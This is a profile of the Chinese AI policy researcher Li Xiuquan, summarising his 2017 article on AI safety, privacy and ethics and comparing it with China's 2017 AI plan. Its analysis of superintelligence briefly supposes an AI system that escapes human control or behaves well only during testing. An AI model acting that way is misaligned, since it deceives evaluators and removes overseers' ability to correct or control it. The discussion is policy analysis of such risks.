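# Li Xiuquan, AI policy researcher at China's CASTED: career and published views

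## Career and posts at CASTED

Li Xiuquan (李修全) is a Chinese AI policy researcher who writes about the risks of AI's spread and how governments should respond. In 2017 Li was an associate research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED, 中国科学技术发展战略研究院), a policy research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Science and Technology. That job title comes from the author note to Li's two-page article *人工智能应用中的安全、隐私和伦理挑战及应对思考* (roughly, "Safety, privacy and ethical challenges in AI applications, and thoughts on how to respond"), published in 2017 in the journal *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报).

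The post matters because CASTED answers to the ministry, which funds AI research and has a large part in carrying out China's national AI strategy. A CASTED researcher who warns about AI therefore works under the officials in charge, but the warning isn't necessarily the ministry's position. Li signed the article alone, and the journal ran it under the heading 科技建议 ("suggestions on science and technology").

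Much of CASTED's work concerns how the state organises science. For example, *国家科研机构在国家战略科技力量中的定位和作用* (Fan and Li, 2022) traces how national research institutions arose, reviews what they have done in China since 1949, and ends with proposals to the state for developing them further. The Li cited here is Li Zhe, another CASTED researcher, and Fan Chunliang works at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

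### The ministry and the 2017 plan

The national strategy is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Its main goal is for China to be the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030.

The drafters wanted a plan because they saw AI as a new field of competition between states and a new source of economic growth, and they hoped it would improve public services in an ageing country. They wrote that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In response, they set out three stages, each with targets for the size of the industry and for the rules.

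| By | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and regulations; capacity to assess and control AI security |
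| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

The last column is closest to Li's subject. The drafters also gave a paragraph to the risks of AI, including changes in employment, violations of privacy and trouble for international norms. They wanted development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The national strategy therefore addressed risk from the start, though the document was mostly about growth and catching up.

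To carry out the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology launched a "major project" on new-generation AI, which in Chinese science policy means a large state programme made up of many separate research projects. Its 2020 guide for applicants, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, lists 22 research tasks and allocates 560 million yuan of state money to them. The guide's five research directions come directly from the plan: big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid systems that combine people and machines, and autonomous systems. Each task would normally support one or two projects lasting three to five years.

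Applicants for work on general-purpose technologies and on applications had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan of state funding. For sensors and chips, the ratio was one to one. By May 2020, the ministry had started two batches of AI projects worth a total of 1 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020).

It also used AI pilot zones, where local governments demonstrate technology and try out policies. The zones began in 2019, according to Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020). There were 18 by May 2023, according to the science minister, Wang Zhigang, quoted on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn.

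AI remained part of the ministry's work after the government reorganised it in 2023. Vice minister Wu Zhaohui was China's lead delegate at that year's AI summit at Bletchley in Britain, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu was still presenting the 2017 plan as the basis of Chinese AI policy at a forum in March 2024, which is summarised in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). This is evidence of continuity at the ministry, but it doesn't show whether CASTED's own position changed.

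### Li's career in the records

The earliest publications that might be Li's are computer science papers on predicting financial markets, by an author whose name appears in Roman letters as "Xiuquan Li". The first is a 2007 conference paper by Li and Deng, *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Turning Points for Chaotic Financial Time Series*. A turning point is the moment when a rising price starts to fall, or a falling one starts to rise.

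Two years later, Li and Deng published the journal article *Trading strategy design in financial investment through a turning points prediction scheme* (2009) with a third author, Luo. Their method combines a neural network with chaotic dynamic analysis, which looks for hidden regularity in a series that seems random. They then used the predictions to design a trading strategy.

These papers may be the start of a career that went from machine learning to AI policy, but the name alone is weak evidence that CASTED's Li Xiuquan wrote them. Romanised Chinese usually omits the tones and always omits the characters, so 李修全 and 李秀全 are both written "Li Xiuquan". The bibliographic entries for the papers give no employer or Chinese name that would link their author to CASTED.

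The acknowledgements in Li's 2017 article list two ministry grants that funded the research, ZLY2015133 and 2016GH010036. Judging by their numbers, the grants were probably awarded in 2015 and 2016.

The 2015 grant came from a ministry fund for research on innovation strategy. It paid for a study of how major science and engineering projects take shape. This is a practical question for a ministry that runs such projects, because someone has to decide which tasks to include, how many teams work on each, and who pays. The AI project of 2020 is one such project, but the grant's title doesn't show whether the study affected it.

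The 2016 grant, titled 中国人工智能2.0规划编制 ("drafting of the China AI 2.0 plan"), came from a ministry fund for reform and development. "China AI 2.0" was very probably a working name for what became the 2017 plan. The ministry was paying for the drafting of a national AI plan the year before the State Council issued one, and "2.0" and "new generation" mean much the same thing.

So Li was doing funded work connected with national AI planning, but it is much harder to say how closely that work was tied to the plan's text. The acknowledgements don't give Li's role in either project. Li could have led one, belonged to a larger team, or written a single background study. Drafting a plan also involves a lot of work that doesn't produce any of its text, such as surveying other countries' policies and meeting with experts.

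The similarities between the plan and Li's article are not enough to credit any passage of the plan to Li. The plan calls for laws, ethical norms and a way to assess AI security, and Li's article recommends legislation, ethical guidelines and safety certification. These ideas were in wide circulation at the time. Li cites one source of them, a May 2016 draft report on civil law rules for robots from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. It is also unclear which parts of the plan Li might have worked on. The article would suggest the passages on risk and regulation, but the 2015 grant would fit those on organising large research programmes just as well.

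The ministry's planning money supported work on the risks of AI. Li credits the AI 2.0 grant in an article entirely about safety, privacy and ethics. Li was therefore thinking about these problems while the plan was taking shape or, at the latest, just after.

Li probably finished the article before the plan's release on 20 July 2017. *Science & Technology Review* appears twice a month, so issue 15 would have come out in August, a few weeks after the release. Yet Li never mentions the plan, even when recommending that China set up a national system for supervising AI, and the acknowledgements still use the name "AI 2.0".

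The author note lists Li as an associate research fellow (副研究员). At Chinese research institutes, this rank is one step below full research fellow (研究员) and roughly level with an associate professor at a university. It is a mid-career rank and doesn't imply authority over policy.

The note covers only 2017. Li's education, start date at CASTED, any later promotion and post in 2026 are unconfirmed, as are any title at CASTED's New Generation AI Development Research Center (新一代人工智能发展研究中心) and any seat on an expert committee. Working at CASTED does not by itself show that Li is a member of the ministry's AI governance committee.

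## Published views on AI safety, privacy and ethics

In the 2017 article, Li argues that AI will bring more risks as it matures and as robots and programs take over more repetitive or dangerous work. Li groups the risks under safety, privacy and ethics, then makes six recommendations. Li gives each risk only a paragraph and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

### Safety

The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (*anquan*), also means security, so Li's safety risks include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. As one example of people misusing AI, Li describes attack software that teaches itself, imitates a computer system's users, and keeps changing its methods to stay in the system as long as possible. Hackers could also use AI to steal private information. Li adds that someone who tailors what each person reads online could sway or even control public opinion.

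Other risks come from defects in the technology or in how people manage it. A company might design or build a robot badly. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, produces black-box models, whose outputs people can't readily explain. Weak protection also counts as a defect, because an intruder could take over a driverless car or a robot and make it hurt people. This overlaps with misuse, but it makes sense to list the flaw separately because catching the intruder wouldn't fix it.

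The most distant risk Li discusses is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intellectual ability. Li imagines machines that evolve on their own, perhaps become self-aware in a humanlike way, and so threaten human control or even survival. Li names Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil as people who worry about unrestrained development. Kurzweil is an odd choice, since the book Li cites, *The Singularity Is Near*, is largely enthusiastic about machines overtaking people.

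Li leaves open whether superintelligence will ever arrive. Li argues that people should consider the danger in advance, because it could break out if the breakthrough came before they had finished preparing. This argument is sensible and holds even if superintelligence is unlikely. But a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on preparing, or what to give up for it.

Li also seems to put too much weight on self-awareness. The article mentions research teams working on machine emotion and consciousness, presumably as a sign of where AI could be heading. But a machine can be hard to control without being conscious. The attack software in Li's own example learns, hides and evades removal, none of which requires consciousness. AI's growing skill at planning and acting on its own would be a better warning sign than research on consciousness.

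### Privacy

Li expects AI to threaten privacy because recent progress in AI has depended on collecting large amounts of data. For example, a smart home might recognise people by their fingerprints or heartbeats, record their lighting and music preferences, and assess their health from how they sleep, eat and exercise. Li notes that such a system could reveal more about people than they know about themselves. Li accepts that this can improve people's lives but objects to companies using the information illegally for profit.

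Cloud storage is another weak point. AI usually needs a lot of computing power, so many developers rent it from cloud services, whose customers share machines. Companies and government bodies have moved data to the cloud because it is cheap and convenient. Attackers can try to reach private information stored there, and Li wants developers to plan for this when they build an application.

The remaining risk is inference from combined records. Someone's browsing history, chats and purchases may each reveal little, but together they can show the person's movements, habits and even character, and a shop can use them to predict what the person will want to buy. This is the hardest of the three risks to deal with, because better security would help protect cloud storage but wouldn't stop a company that lawfully holds all the records from inferring something its customers never disclosed. Li says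 only that people should work out privacy rules while they develop the applications.

In all three cases the threat comes from businesses or attackers. Li mentions government bodies as customers of cloud services but doesn't discuss how the state itself might use personal data. This is a large gap, because the 2017 plan calls for the state to use much the same techniques. In DigiChina's translation, the plan calls for biometric identification, video analysis and new police products, and expresses the hope that AI will help to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Li may have avoided the subject because CASTED works under a ministry, may not have seen state use as a privacy problem, or may have lacked space in a two-page article.

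### Ethics

Li calls ethics the most distinctive kind of problem AI may bring, and begins with the rules machines should follow. One example is whether a driverless car that can't brake in time for three pedestrians should hit them or turn and hit one person at the roadside. This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people.

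Li doesn't answer the question. The example shows how AI turns everyday moral questions into rules inside a system. A human driver would react in an instant, but a self-driving car's designers have to decide beforehand or leave the outcome to whatever the software happens to do. Li warns that a machine built without regard for social ethics might decide by a logic unlike that of humans, with serious consequences. That seems right, but people disagree about the three pedestrians, so designers told to follow society's rules still wouldn't know which way the car should turn.

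Li then asks whether machines are entitled to make decisions at all, and treats this as a separate question from safety. Researchers were already testing AI in court case analysis, medical diagnosis and command, where it had to outplay an opponent. Good test results won't settle the question, because a machine might judge cases more accurately than a judge and still have no right to sentence anyone. Li also expects people to rely more on machines as the machines overtake them in particular fields. If so, the question will become more urgent as AI improves.

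The plan promotes some of these uses, including AI to support military command and decision-making, as DigiChina's translation shows, and AI to improve judicial services. This doesn't contradict Li, because supporting a commander or judge is different from replacing one. But a commander or judge who always accepts the AI's advice is in practice letting it decide.

Li also asks who is responsible for what a machine learns from its users, citing a foreign chatbot that began swearing and making racist remarks less than 24 hours after it went online. Li doesn't name the chatbot, but the description fits Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Li thinks that machines may develop different personalities under their users' influence, even if they never become conscious, and that users may therefore need to take moral or even legal responsibility for them, much as a guardian does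 for a child.

The comparison works best for a household robot with one owner and badly for Tay, which talked to crowds of strangers, some of whom were trying to corrupt it. It is hard to say which of them was its guardian. Microsoft also shared responsibility because it had chosen to let the chatbot learn from them, whereas a child has no manufacturer to share responsibility with the parents.

### The six recommendations

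Li first recommends that basic AI research prioritise developing models that people can explain, understand and predict. When an AI system behaves abnormally, people struggle to explain why, and its developers can't accurately predict the limits of its behaviour. The other recommendations partly depend on this one, because inspectors who can't tell why a car crashed will find it hard to say whether the next version is safe.

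Li next recommends legislation. Li notes that the European Union and Japan had begun to explore new laws, and wants China to define the legal subjects in important uses of AI, along with their rights, duties and liabilities. Li doesn't say whether a machine could be one of those subjects, but the European Parliament draft that Li cites had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons".

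Li also proposes an ethical code that would show designers and manufacturers how to assess a robot's moral risks and have them build society's rules into the system from the start. Li recommends higher product safety standards, for example in chip design, and a certification scheme with strict tests. A reliable system should cope with different working conditions and withstand deliberate attacks. Li expects certification to help the industry too, because the public will trust products that pass.

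In addition to certification, Li wants the state to supervise AI from algorithm design through data collection and product development to use, because AI systems keep learning and exploring after release. A certified system may behave differently a few months after inspectors tested it, and two copies of the same product may come to behave differently if their owners treat them differently. The chatbot Tay, for example, might have passed a test on the morning of its release.

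This argument is weaker for a model whose developers stop its learning before release. Even then, people can connect the model to new tools or use it in ways the inspectors never considered, so there is still a case for monitoring it. The supervisors Li proposes would also check how companies collect data and punish those that break the rules, which a product test can't do. Li wants the system to be national, open and transparent, and to push companies to regulate themselves.

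Li's last recommendation is global governance, with clear and separate duties for scientists, governments and international organisations. Countries would jointly study shared problems such as robot ethics, exchange experience of law and regulation, and adopt common technical and safety standards.

Privacy takes up a third of Li's account of the risks, but none of the six recommendations is mainly about it. Supervising data collection would help protect privacy, and new laws might too, but Li doesn't say what companies should be forbidden to collect or infer.

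### Whether they would help with superintelligence

Li doesn't mention superintelligence in any of the recommendations, though research on explainable models would probably help most in making it safe. If developers could see why a system acts as it does and predict what it will do next, they might notice a dangerous one before releasing it. But the methods would have to keep working on systems more capable than the people checking them, which is much harder than explaining why a robot arm jammed.

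An ethical code would at least make developers think about what rules a powerful machine should follow. But Li's scenario involves machines that evolve on their own, and they might not keep the rules their designers gave them. Li doesn't discuss how to make those rules last.

Laws and certification would be less effective. The threat of liability can make a company more careful, but compensation can't remedy a permanent loss of human control. Certification works when a product can't do harm before it is approved, but a superintelligent system might be dangerous while still in the laboratory, or might behave well only during testing.

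Li wants state supervision to begin with algorithm design, so it could reach that laboratory. Its value would depend on the supervisors' powers there. Li would let them punish violations but doesn't say whether they could stop a project that broke no rule but looked too dangerous to continue. Global governance also matters, because one country's restrictions don't bind developers elsewhere. Here too, Li asks for joint research and common standards but proposes no limit on what anyone may build.

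The recommendations don't fully match Li's argument about timing. If the danger is that a breakthrough comes before people are ready, they can prepare faster or delay the breakthrough, but Li considers only preparation. Proposals to slow AI down were rare in 2017, so Li was hardly alone in this. An advantage of the six recommendations is that they would all be useful against ordinary accidents and crimes even if superintelligence never came.

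### Comparison with the 2017 plan

The plan's drafters proposed safeguards in all six of Li's areas. The comparison below uses DigiChina's translation.

| Area | Li's article | The 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI | Develop models that people can understand and predict | Include interpretability when evaluating AI systems |
| Law | Define legal subjects, rights, duties and liabilities in important uses | Define the same things and make responsibility traceable; begin with uses such as driverless cars and service robots |
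| Ethics | Write a code for developers and show them how to assess a robot's moral risks | Write a code for AI design, assess harms and benefits, and prepare for emergencies |
| Certification | Raise safety standards and test products strictly | Promote certification and build a test platform that serves several fields |
| Supervision | Oversee algorithm design, product development, data collection and use | Oversee algorithm design, product development and use; hold designers accountable |
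| Global governance | Study shared problems, cooperate on law and regulation, and unify standards | Study shared problems, cooperate on law and rules, and help develop international standards |

Li's views match the drafters' most closely on supervision. Both ask for an "open and transparent" system that covers the whole process, and they name almost the same stages in the same order. Both also want to punish misconduct and encourage companies to regulate themselves. Li adds data collection to the stages, and the drafters divide the system into two tiers, one to hold designers accountable and the other to supervise use.

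The two texts probably have a common origin, since widely held ideas could explain why both favour regulation but not easily why their wording is so similar. Li had funding from the grant for drafting the plan, so Li may have written some of the shared language, copied it from a draft, or taken it from the same background papers as the drafters. The wording alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

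Li's emphasis also differs from the drafters'. They wanted officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, whereas Li doesn't discuss jobs and treats ethics as something to deal with now. The drafters present their laws and ethical norms as ways to promote AI's development, while Li presents them mainly as answers to risk.

### Later developments

Officials have since addressed some of these issues, though nothing connects their work to Li's article. On 25 September 2021, China's national AI governance committee issued a set of ethical norms, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The norms contain six basic requirements, including privacy protection and human control, and 18 more specific ones. They apply to those who manage, supply and use AI as well as those who develop it, so they are broader than the developers' code Li had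 proposed and closer to Li's view that users share responsibility.

International cooperation has also advanced, at least formally. On 16 July 2026, 29 founding members signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, Xinhua reported. The next day, China's president, Xi Jinping, opened a conference there and called for countries to coordinate their governance rules and technical standards, much as Li had recommended in 2017. Xi also criticised countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. That dispute hinders common safety standards, because governments that see AI as a security contest have reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of their systems.
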